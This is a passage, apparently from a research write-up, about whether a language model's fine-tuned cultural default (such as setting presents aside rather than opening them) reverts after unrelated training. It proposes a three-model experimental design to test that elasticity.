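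None of these experiments gives a model a new cultural default, trains it on something unrelated and then tests whether the old one returns. The closest results on culture come from models that had not first been adapted to a new default. Yamamoto and colleagues found that unrelated training can weaken cultural knowledge, and Choenni and colleagues found that fine-tuning on general text changed many weakly held answers. In an adapted model, either effect could look like the old default returning.

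A proper test would therefore need at least three copies of a model. The first would learn to put presents aside, the second to open them even more consistently, and the third would learn neither. All three would then get the same insurance training. If the model is elastic, the first two should move back towards the base model from opposite sides. If all three move towards "open it now", the insurance data itself probably contains the Anglophone default.
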